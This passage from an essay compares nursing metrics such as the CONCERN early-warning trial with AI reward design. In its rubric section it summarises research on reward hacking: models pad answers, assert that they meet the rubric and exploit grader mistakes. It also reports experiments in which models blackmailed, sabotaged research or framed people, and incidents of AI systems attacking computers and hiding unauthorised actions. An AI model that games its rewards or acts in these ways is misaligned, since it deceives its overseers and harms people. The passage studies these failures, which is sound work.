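The Dutch team turned nine of the indicators into a checklist, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score. It leaves out knowing without a reason, but nurses separately recorded whether they were worried. In *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (2017), Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues describe its use with 3,522 patients on three surgical wards. Of these patients, 97 moved unexpectedly to intensive or high-dependency care, and five died unexpectedly. The table shows how well different information predicted these 102 events.

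| Information | C-statistic |
|---|---|
| Worry alone | 0.81 |
| The nine indicators | 0.85 |
| A score based on vital signs | 0.86 |
| The indicators, with worry added | 0.87 |
| The indicators, with the vital-sign score added | 0.91 |

The indicators predicted better than worry alone, which is surprising if nurses mostly cannot put their judgement into words. Adding worry to the indicators still raised the c-statistic by 0.02. This small gain may roughly measure what the nurses sensed but could not express through the checklist, much like the articulability gap that Spangher and colleagues measured. However, one of the nine indicators is the nurse's own impression of the patient, so the checklist includes some unexplained judgement.

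Nurses with a checklist did not always act on their worry. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) counted 605 occasions when nurses were worried although the patient's vital signs were normal. The nurses called the doctor on 62 of them, and more than half of those calls led to necessary treatment. The study can't show how often a doctor was also needed on the other 543 occasions.

A later Belgian scale consists of nine cues, such as restlessness, a staring gaze or a change in skin colour. The nurse rates each as absent, present or very present. In *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale with the National Early Warning Score*, Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues (2024) tested it on 313 patients. Ten of them died, needed the resuscitation team or moved unexpectedly to intensive care within 24 hours. The scale flagged nine of the ten, and a vital-sign score flagged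 three. Ten patients are too few for a firm comparison, and 22 of the 31 patients the scale flagged had none of these events.

Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024), in *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, object that the scale does not define the difference between "present" and "very present", and that its item on skin colour works badly for Black patients. Nurses therefore still need judgement to fill it in, but the scale divides one large judgement into nine smaller ones, which are probably easier to teach and easier for a colleague to check.

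### Inferring worry from the chart

Unlike scores and checklists, a system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) doesn't give nurses more to chart. Researchers at Columbia University and their colleagues in Boston built it on the idea that a worried nurse charts differently, even if she tells no one she is worried.

Their early studies supported this. According to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, a 2013 analysis found that nurses recorded 6 to 10 more vital signs and about one more optional comment over 48 hours for patients who died than for those who survived.

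The system works in four steps:

1. A nurse notices a small change and responds to it. She may check the patient's vital signs every two hours when the unit requires it only every six, check at an unusual time, or add an optional comment. She may also hold back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because a pulse that is usually about 90 has fallen to about 60.
2. Software collects the past 24 hours of entries. It mainly counts how often and when the nurse made each type of entry and ignores the measured values, though it also searches her notes for signs of concern.
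3. A model estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. The researchers developed it from 217,166 hospital admissions between 2015 and 2019, using cardiac arrest, sepsis, death, an emergency call or a transfer to intensive care as proxies for deterioration.
4. Every hour, the system displays the risk as a green, yellow or red icon on the list of patients that nurses and doctors see when they log in. They can click on it to see which charting patterns produced the colour.

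The two-hourly checks and metoprolol examples come from the supplement to Rossetti's *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2025), the published report of the trial. In *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (2021), Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues explain why counting entries can reveal problems that the recorded values don't show. For example, a nurse may keep increasing a patient's oxygen supply so that his charted blood oxygen stays normal. Nurses tend to add a comment in this situation, and these comments turned out to be a strong sign of trouble.

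In the 2021 paper, a red CONCERN icon was about as informative about an event 48 hours later as a high vital-sign score was about an event six hours later. The researchers often say, more broadly, that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other systems, but the finding doesn't mean that the icon turned red 42 hours before the other alarm in a typical patient.

### Testing CONCERN on the wards

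In the preprint *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) report randomly assigning 74 hospital units in two health systems in the north-eastern United States, half to CONCERN and half to usual care. The health systems took part one after the other, each for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022. The researchers analysed 60,893 admissions.

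| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 admissions) | Usual care (27,869 admissions) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 |

A hazard ratio compares the risk in the two groups at any point in the stay, so 0.644 means the risk of death was about 36% lower with CONCERN. The 95% confidence interval was 0.532 to 0.778. The published version has the same result, and NEJM Journal Watch reports its death rates as 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or about one death fewer for every 250 patients. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

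The preprint reports an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but its adjusted ratio of 0.914 and its average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours both imply 8.6%. Liu, who summarised the published version for the website JournalFeed, repeats the 11.2% next to a ratio of 0.91, so the published version seems to contain the same mistake. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* correctly describes the reduction as "more than half a day", since the difference is about 15 hours.

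The way the researchers counted deaths matters more. They followed each patient only to the first bad event, so a death after sepsis or an unplanned transfer did not count as a death. CONCERN led to more transfers, so more deaths could have gone uncounted. But the adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than under usual care, so nearly all the additional patients in intensive care would have had to die to cancel the benefit, which is unlikely. A follow-up study of 1,013 unplanned transfers also found lower mortality among patients from CONCERN units, though perhaps partly because those units transferred patients who were less seriously ill.

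The trial tested a package that included staff training and a warning that the whole team could see. The comparison units got no new warning, so the trial can't show whether an equally visible warning based on vital signs would have saved as many lives.

*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of information directly. It used records of 63,285 intensive-care patients, from a database covering 208 American hospitals, to predict death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead. Its main measure was the F-measure, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of events a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

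| Information | Events caught | Alarms that were correct | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and consciousness | 24% | 12% | 0.16 |
| Charting patterns | 23% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 |

Charting patterns therefore contain information that the vital signs lack, and vice versa. The comparison with vital signs is somewhat unfair, because the vital-sign model was a fixed scoring rule while the other two learned from the data. Even the combined model missed 72% of the events, and about three in four of its alarms were false. This signal is hard to find in intensive care because nurses there check everyone often. The database also lacked the time of day, so the models could not account for whether a nurse had checked at an odd hour.

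### What CONCERN learned from nurses

CONCERN learned to predict events that the researchers had already decided were bad. It uses nurses' tacit knowledge of how to spot trouble, but it did not learn from them which events are bad. Inferring nurses' aims from their behaviour would be a different and harder task.

Excluding certain patients made it easier to agree on which events were bad. The trial excluded people in hospice, palliative or comfort care, and those who had refused resuscitation or a breathing tube. Wan and colleagues also left out patients receiving comfort care, and the Dutch study left out those whom doctors could not cure or would not send to intensive care. These exclusions make sense for a tool meant to prevent deaths, but they remove many of the patients for whom it is hardest to decide what care should aim for.

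Suppose the woman with advanced cancer who had stopped praying is now dying and wants only comfort. A good nurse might stop taking her blood pressure so that she can sleep, and sit with her for half an hour when she wakes. CONCERN would have fewer entries than usual to analyse, and none for that half hour. The nurse's colleagues could not tell from its colour whether the woman was receiving good care.

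Even for other patients, it can be unclear whether an event is good or bad. The researchers trained the model to treat an unplanned transfer to intensive care as a sign of deterioration. When the trial found more of these transfers, they argued that early transfer gives doctors a chance to save the patient. Both views are reasonable, because a transfer can be both evidence of a crisis and the right response to it. The Belgian study has a similar problem. Its secondary outcome counted a doctor's decision to limit a patient's treatment as an adverse event, although for some patients that decision is good care.

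Staff decide when to transfer patients and make emergency calls, so a model trained on these events partly learns when staff will act. Wan and colleagues avoided this by predicting only deaths and cardiac arrests.

A model that learns from nurses' attention could also learn their blind spots. If nurses checked patients less often when they didn't share a language, CONCERN might rate those patients as safer than they were. The developers corrected the 2021 version's scores for demographic bias. A later analysis of the trial found that the risk of death fell more among patients whose main language was not English, the opposite of what such a blind spot would suggest.

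### What could break the signal

CONCERN works only as long as nurses' charting reflects their own decisions. Rossetti and colleagues, whose 2026 paper gave the example of the drip line left in on purpose, list twelve cautions, all beginning "Do Not Assume". In short, developers should not assume that:

1. missing data mean missed care
2. nurses should always follow a protocol exactly
3. all entries are equally significant
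4. they understand why a nurse made an entry, or how its timing relates to the care
5. they know which procedures and protocols applied
6. hospitals with the same software use the same settings
7. all values are reliable
8. values in structured fields make clinical sense and don't vary over time
9. a database query has found everything relevant
10. short comments and rarely used fields have little value
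11. the same information stays in the same field over the years
12. the data are consistent across periods, units and hospitals, or complete

CONCERN depends heavily on the assumption that a nurse who takes the time to record something optional probably has a very good reason. This assumption holds only while the entry is optional. If a hospital saw that comments on oxygen levels were useful and required one every shift, the comments would stop showing which patients worried the nurse. Removing the optional fields to save nurses time would also lose that information.

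Automatic charting poses a similar problem. If a monitor sends a patient's pulse to the record every few minutes, the number of entries no longer depends on whether a nurse chose to check. She may look at the screen six times in an hour without adding an entry. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* recommends that hospitals with wireless monitors also ask nurses to record their worry, for example with the Dutch checklist. That would bring back some of the charting that CONCERN avoids.

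Ambient listening software, which drafts entries from what people say at the bedside, might capture a remark such as "you look paler than this morning" that a busy nurse would never have typed. But it would record such remarks for every patient, so the presence of a comment would be weaker evidence that the nurse was concerned. Rossetti and colleagues mention the technology only as one of the differences between hospitals that may not be visible in exported data, and its effect on CONCERN has yet to be measured.

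Ordinary hospital changes can also cause a model to make errors. In one example from the cautions, patients on a cancer ward, 10 North, move to 10 South for two months after a pipe bursts. A developer who identifies cancer patients by their ward would then misclassify them. Similarly, if a hospital began to require vital signs every two hours instead of every six, a model trained under the old rule could classify routine checks as signs of a nurse's worry.

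Nurses may also chart differently once they know a system scores their charting. A nurse who can't get a doctor to come might take an extra blood pressure reading to try to turn the icon yellow. This could help her patient, but if many nurses did it, doctors would learn to ignore yellow. Even if nobody tries to influence the score, a yellow icon may lead a nurse to check more often, and her extra checks may keep it yellow. The risk of distorted charting would presumably grow if managers used the scores to allocate staff or judge nurses.

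The trial team expected that charting might change and planned to update the model every three months. After an interim check at the first health system, it concluded that no update was necessary and kept the same version throughout. That is reassuring about the first year of use, but not about use over many years or in hospitals that attach rewards to the score. The researchers are now extending CONCERN to children's wards and emergency departments, where nurses' charting habits may differ.

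CONCERN automatically compares the volume of each type of entry with past levels and emails the team if something looks wrong. This should catch a field that disappears after a software update, but it would be much less likely to catch a change in why nurses fill in a field if they kept filling it in about as often.

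## What does this history imply for writing AI rewards?

Optional comments about a patient's oxygen are useful to CONCERN only if nurses aren't required to write them. This problem is worse for AI rewards, because training keeps changing the system in whatever direction raises the score.

### What happens to a value that nobody named

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved what can happen when a score leaves something out. In their model, a person must use a robot to improve the world. A state of the world, *s*, consists of *L* attributes that she values, and attribute *i* cannot fall below a minimum *b*ᵢ. Her utility *U*(*s*) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* is a function that also rises with every attribute. At the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. The robot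 has no access to *U*. It has a proxy utility that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

According to their first theorem, if this process settles at some final state, every unnamed attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a named attribute, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

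The loss from this can be limited. When the nurse with ten hours to divide cared only about charted hours, she gave no time to comfort, and her patients lost 29% of the benefit. The loss stopped there because time spent on comfort can't fall below zero. The second theorem covers cases where the loss can be arbitrarily large. It requires that, for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, which is typical when each good has diminishing returns. Then, for any level of utility we pick, the robot ends below it if the minimum of some unnamed attribute is low enough.

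Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation feed whose score includes advertising revenue and engagement but not diversity or the community's well-being. As the feed optimizes this score, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. Good early results are therefore weak evidence that a score is safe to keep optimizing.

Nursing meets only some of the theorems' conditions:

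| Condition | On a ward | In training an AI on a fixed score |
|---|---|---|
| The score names only some of what people value | Usually true | Usually true |
| Goods compete for resources | True of typing at a desk, false when a nurse comforts a patient while checking his drip | Often true, since each addition to an answer makes the rest harder to find |
| Only the score guides the agent | False, because nurses care about patients | Nearly true of the training process |
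| The agent pushes the score to its limit | False | Partly true, since training stops at some point |
| Omitted goods can fall very low | True at worst, as at Stafford | Depends on the task |
| Nobody revises the score | False, as the German reform showed | Often true within one training run |

The surveys of missed care fit this picture. Nurses often left out comforting patients, but comfort was nowhere near its minimum.

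Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. If the robot must leave every unnamed attribute exactly as it was, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard in practice because nobody has a list of the unnamed attributes. Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy at short intervals so that it always names what matters most at the time. This works only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast she can react. Germany took 22 years to replace its minutes of care, and NIC's editors take four to six years over an edition, which would be far too slow for revising a reward.

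### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance, and practically nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. They argue that rewards are incomplete for similar reasons, so a faulty reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

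Their reasons fit the nursing lists well. Drafters fail to think of something, find it too much work to write down, or can't describe it in a way an outsider could verify. They may also leave a term vague on purpose to stop somebody from exploiting it, as the Iowa team did when it kept its descriptions of nurses' activities loose enough to frustrate accountants.

People cope with these gaps because a contract is only part of what guides them. Suppose someone is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her path. She walks around the vase even though her contract doesn't mention it. She knows that she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it, and that a court would probably treat care for the vase as an implied term. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock the vase over. Like the human mover, a nurse who reads NIC's entry on spiritual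 support learns most of what its 13 activities leave out from her training and colleagues.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn. They don't think a programmer could simply install the right norms, because the correct action depends on the circumstances. For example, if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the mover should probably break the vase, unless the patients regard it as sacred.

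In 2018 this was a proposal for research. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people condemn, and would easily identify that the mover should avoid the vase. But a model that can state a norm won't necessarily follow it after training on a score that omits it.

### Rubrics as rewards

The nearest AI counterpart to the list of activities in a NIC entry is a rubric used as a reward. Each question has its own rubric, which may deduct points for things the answer should not do. In a typical set-up, the model writes eight answers to the same question, and a second AI model marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the points earned, less any penalties, divided by the most points an answer could earn. Training then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average.

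The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries. National Law Review's *HealthBench* adds that the physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation, under themes such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, a researcher connected with MedHELM, another medical test, called physician-written criteria "a very good way" to evaluate answers. HealthBench's criteria have an advantage over NIC because physicians wrote them for particular conversations, whereas NIC's entry on anxiety has to serve every anxious patient.

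HealthBench began as a test, but researchers have since used it as a reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models on 4,000 of HealthBench's conversations and kept the other 1,000 for evaluation. A nursing code similarly changes from a measure to an incentive when a hospital's income starts to depend on it.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on medical rubrics and had three leading AI models compare its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower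 for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' points were for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. A committee can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead or bore the reader. NIC has the same slant. Nearly all of the fifteen activities in its entry for Humor are things to do rather than things to avoid.

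Training also exploited graders' mistakes. With a weak grader, the share of newly earned medical points that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. A common mistake was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. On HealthBench, the model's score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, much like the recommendation feed. With a stronger grader, the judges rejected only 15% to 21% of new points, and the share didn't grow. But the preference for the original model came from a run with the stronger grader, so better checking of the same list didn't solve the problem.

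*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that some answers earned credit by asserting that they were correct or complied with the rubric. Average scores fell when the researchers regraded such answers with instructions to ignore those claims. At one stage of training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric scores no longer separated better answers from worse ones. Similarly, staff at Stafford had found it easier to enter false waiting times than to reduce the actual waits.

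A second group of researchers found a larger effect and explained it differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained another small model on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the share of points it earned on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

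The researchers blame the way the reward adds up points for separate items. If a correct decision about emergency care adds as much as a reminder to drink water, a model can make up for missing the first by including more of the second. They checked this by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about the size of the change from a harmless paraphrase.

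AI models, not clinicians, judged the answers in both studies, and the trained models were much smaller than leading models. The harm also varied by field. In writing, the same kind of training raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers don't know why. So training on rubrics can improve answers, but a rising rubric score doesn't prove that it has.

### Full marks for frightening the patient

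An invented rubric for the frightened man shows how this happens. Suppose he has a tablet by his bed and types to the hospital's AI assistant that something in his arm keeps beeping and he wants it out. One possible answer is:

"I understand that you feel frightened, which is common in hospital. Infusion pumps sound an alarm when a bag is empty, when air enters the line or when something blocks it. Do not pull out the drip, because you could bleed, get an infection or miss essential medicine. Try breathing in for four seconds and out for six. You can press the call button for a nurse. What is worrying you most?"

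A shorter answer is "That sounds frightening. Pumps often beep for ordinary reasons, such as a bag running low. Leave the tube where it is and press the call button so a nurse can look at it with you."

| Criterion | Points | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges his fear | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains why pumps beep | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tells him to leave the drip in, and why | 4 | 4 | 0 |
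| Tells him how to call a nurse | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests a way to calm his breathing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Asks what worries him most | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Promises that nothing is wrong | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 24 | 24 (100%) | 14 (58%) |

Most nurses would surely prefer the short answer. Every criterion is sensible, and the long answer is true and polite. But it gives a frightened man three things to worry about (air in the line, bleeding and infection), and he doesn't learn that he can call somebody until the fifth sentence.

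Adding a penalty for mentioning dangers the man didn't ask about would fix the long answer, but training might then favour an answer with nine breathing exercises. A broader criterion, such as "Does not make him more afraid", covers both problems. However, it depends on the grader's sense of what frightens people, so the rubric writer again has to choose between a criterion that is easy to check and one that is faithful to the aim. A language model can apply the broad criterion to a text, which a keyword-counting program could not do, but it would still need information about the patient. A man who repairs pumps for a living might find the long answer more reassuring. Neither version of the rubric measures whether he let go of the tube.

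### Repairs

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests several ways to limit the damage. One sorts the criteria into a few groups and awards points for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Another has the grader read the whole list and give a single score. The paper's own method rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as that the answer must not delay urgent care.

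| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added criterion by criterion | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| The same criteria, with one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss without changing the criteria, so the list's contents can't fully explain the loss. The best repair still left the model well below where it started, because it could keep earning points by adding material for each group. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics neglect what to avoid, may account for some of the rest.

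The researchers also tried penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, a crude version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy. The penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much. Dropping the reward and training the model to imitate example answers worked best. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage also improved, though the model did worse on a medical exam.

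Other repairs add to the list or make it harder to exploit. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) added a penalty for text that contained little information, because its model was writing long, circular answers to trigger keyword matches. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each training step, much as an inspector might check different things on each visit. This should discourage a model from tailoring its answers to one fixed list, but it can't protect anything that was never on the list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and corrects them before training.

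*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some aspects of quality got steadily worse as the total score rose, and that training favoured the aspects with the most criteria. One of its remedies compares answers separately on each aspect. The other uses people's or models' overall preferences between answers to look for aspects the rubric missed, which is a step towards learning values instead of writing them down.

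### Rules or reasons

NIC fixes the labels and leaves the activities open, relying on nurses to choose well. A rubric gives no credit for anything it leaves open. A third option is to explain why some actions are better than others and leave the choice to the reader's judgement. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude takes this approach by describing how Claude should act and why.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches in experiments on older Claude models. The experiments tested whether a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when a fictional scenario gave it a motive and an opportunity. One model did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI did the right thing lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about ethics, the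 rate fell to about 3%.

They then tried examples in which Claude advised a person facing a dilemma rather than facing one itself. These examples worked as well with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader test of misconduct. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

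These results suggest that giving reasons works better than giving only examples of correct behaviour, but they don't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. In the advice experiment, Claude drafted each example answer and then rewrote it to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, misconduct rose to 19%, so some of the benefit may have come from better answers in general. The scenarios also involved serious misconduct such as blackmail, and avoiding that is a much lower standard than comforting someone well.

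Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorised actions. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on correct actions alone, and a method can beat the alternatives on several tests and still fail in untested situations. But Lindsey's report means that explaining the reasons is not yet a dependable substitute for specifying what matters.

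Reasons can also be too general. Psychotherapists learn in training when to withhold reassurance because it would help an anxious person keep avoiding what he fears. In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) object that current constitutions would not give a model this guidance, and argue that without such detail it falls back on being agreeable. NIC's entries are more useful here than a broad statement of principle because somebody who knew the work wrote down what it involves.

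### The case for writing values down

Williams and colleagues also make the strongest argument for explicit values, which is that people can't challenge a value that nobody has stated. A clinician may disagree with how a model responds to distressed people, a regulator may doubt that it is fit for use, and a patient from another culture may have different beliefs about what would help. Each of them needs something definite to object to. A model trained without stated values still learns from its data and rewards to favour some kinds of answer, but outsiders have to infer which.

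Nursing supports this argument. Because the Iowa team had published NIC, William Cody could attack it for adopting one view of nursing. German families could point to the exact rule that excluded the hours they spent watching over a relative with dementia, and parliament eventually changed it. If assessors had relied on unspoken judgement, the same omission might have been much harder to prove. But publication was not enough. Cody didn't get the list he wanted, and the families waited years, so people also need a way to get the text changed.

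Williams and colleagues propose a clinical constitution, which health professions would write with people who have used their services. It would put long-term well-being above immediate reassurance, and honesty above comfortable agreement. They want it to allow for several therapeutic approaches and to vary with the culture it serves. Developers would have to show that they had trained the model towards these values and were monitoring it for slow harms, such as growing dependence. They admit that even an excellent constitution would reach the model through other models' judgements, each a further proxy.

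A value can be written down without being turned into points. Buurtzorg's nurses code their work in detail, but the codes have little effect on what Buurtzorg earns. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly draw on the economics of employees with several tasks to suggest that designers should sometimes leave an easily measured result out of the reward, or reward it only weakly, if other important results can't be rewarded at all. A developer could therefore publish a full account of good care and use it to criticise a model's answers, but base the reward on only part of it.

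### Nurses cared before there was a code

The analogy's main weakness is that nursing codes described the work of people who already cared about patients. The Iowa team could leave out a hand on the arm because nurses would offer one anyway. In the example of the nurse with ten hours, a small reward for charting did little harm because the nurse cared about patients. An AI system's reward helps form whatever the system has in place of that concern. If the score leaves out comfort, the system may have no other reason to provide it.

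Nursing suggests that a worker's own aims, which economists usually treat as an obstacle to directing her, can also be a safeguard, because they limit the damage when an employer's instructions are poor. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a human worker has her own interests and needs a reason to serve her employer, whereas an AI system seems to have only the goal its designer gave it. On that view, the AI system should be easier to direct.

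However, a language model has already learned from human text and earlier training before rubric training begins. Because of this, the model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave appropriate answers about half the time at the start. When the researchers repeated the rubric training, its score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. By contrast, managers at Stafford put nurses under pressure for years, and some nurses, like Helene Donnelly, still objected.

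A model may also start with something worse than a nurse's upbringing. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, Claude tends to act like the AIs in the stories it was trained on, many of which are about machines that turn on people. In one test, it behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is partly why they wrote new stories to train it on.

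They also found that the improvement from such stories and documents lasted through later training with rewards. That offers some hope of giving a model something like concern before anyone starts to score it. But those rewards didn't favor acting against what the model had learned. A harder test would be to train a model this way, reward it on a medical rubric that omits comfort, and see whether it still tells the frightened man about the call button first.

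## What does this history imply for AI that learns values from people?

CONCERN's developers decided beforehand which events were bad, whereas value learning is meant to infer people's aims as well, from what they do or which answers they prefer.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make somebody's behaviour sensible. Economists have long done something similar. Rawat and Rust survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and describe the largest real application they know of, in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and using it to recommend routes improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

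People make mistakes, so most methods assume that they usually, but not always, choose the better action. A common version gives the probability that a person chooses action *a* as

P(*a*) = exp(β*Q*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*a*′))

*Q*(*a*) is the total reward she can expect if she does *a* and then acts as well as possible. The sum is over all the actions she could have taken, including *a*. The number β measures how reliably she picks the best action, from choosing at random when β is zero to almost never making a mistake when it is high. The learner looks for rewards that make the observed behaviour probable.

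Usually, many different rewards could explain the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that some of this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. A nurse who sits with the frightened man until he lets go of his drip may want him to feel safe or may just want a quiet ward, and on her ward both aims could lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate find that the ambiguity is harmless while the system stays in the setting where it learned, but that nobody can guarantee good results in a new one. If the system could offer a sedative, for example, a reward for quiet would favour it much more often than a reward for making patients feel safe.

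They also find that a slight error about how far ahead a person plans, or about what her actions lead to, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. A nurse who spends 20 minutes walking a frail man to the window is thinking of the strength he will need next week. A learner that assumes she cares only about today's shift has to attribute the walk to some other motive.

### The conversation she had no time for

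Suppose a nurse has 20 minutes left on her shift. She gives the medicines that are due and doesn't sit down with a woman who wanted to talk. An AI learning the nurse's values starts by assuming that giving the medicines is worth 4 units to her and the conversation either 3 (a lot) or 0.5 (a little), with equal probability.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes how such a learner updates its beliefs. The learner multiplies the prior probability of each value by the chance that the nurse would have acted as she did if that value were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. That chance depends on what else she could have done. She had time for only one of the two tasks, but a learner that sees the chart and doesn't know how much time she had may assume that she could have done both.

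With β at 1 and the correct options, a nurse who values the conversation at 3 gives the medicines with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or 0.73. A nurse who values it at 0.5 does so with probability 0.97. If the nurse gives the medicines, the learner's belief that she values the conversation at 3 therefore falls from 50% to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.97), or 43%. If the learner wrongly adds the option of doing both, worth 7 to the first nurse and 4.5 to the second, the probabilities of giving only the medicines become 0.047 and 0.37, and the learner's belief falls to 11%.

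| What the learner thinks she could have done | Belief that she values conversation a lot, β = 1 | The same, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines or conversation | 43% | 49% |
| Medicines, conversation or both | 11% | 0.07% |

A learner that has the nurse's options right learns little from her choice, as it should, because she would probably give the medicines first whether or not she valued conversation. If the learner wrongly includes doing both among her options, assuming that she chooses carefully makes the error worse, since a careful nurse who valued conversation would surely have done both. Nurses often leave out comforting and talking when they are short of time, so a learner could repeat this mistake across many wards, and more data would only make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

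Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind with simulated people and robots in small grid worlds. The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot often acted the same way despite the error. But some losses were large, and in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. Google Maps may be an easier case because a map shows which roads a driver could have taken.

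The nurse's reason is not tacit, because she could say "I ran out of time". A hospital could also give the learner its staffing figures. Comparing busy and quiet shifts would help too, though English nurses with only four patients still reported leaving out several kinds of care.

Imitation learning, in which a system copies behaviour without inferring a reward, doesn't solve the problem. A system that copied this nurse would skip the conversation too, even if it had time to talk. To be useful, it would have to work out what she would do with more time, and Skalse and Abate offer no guarantee for a new setting like that.

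### Choosing between two answers

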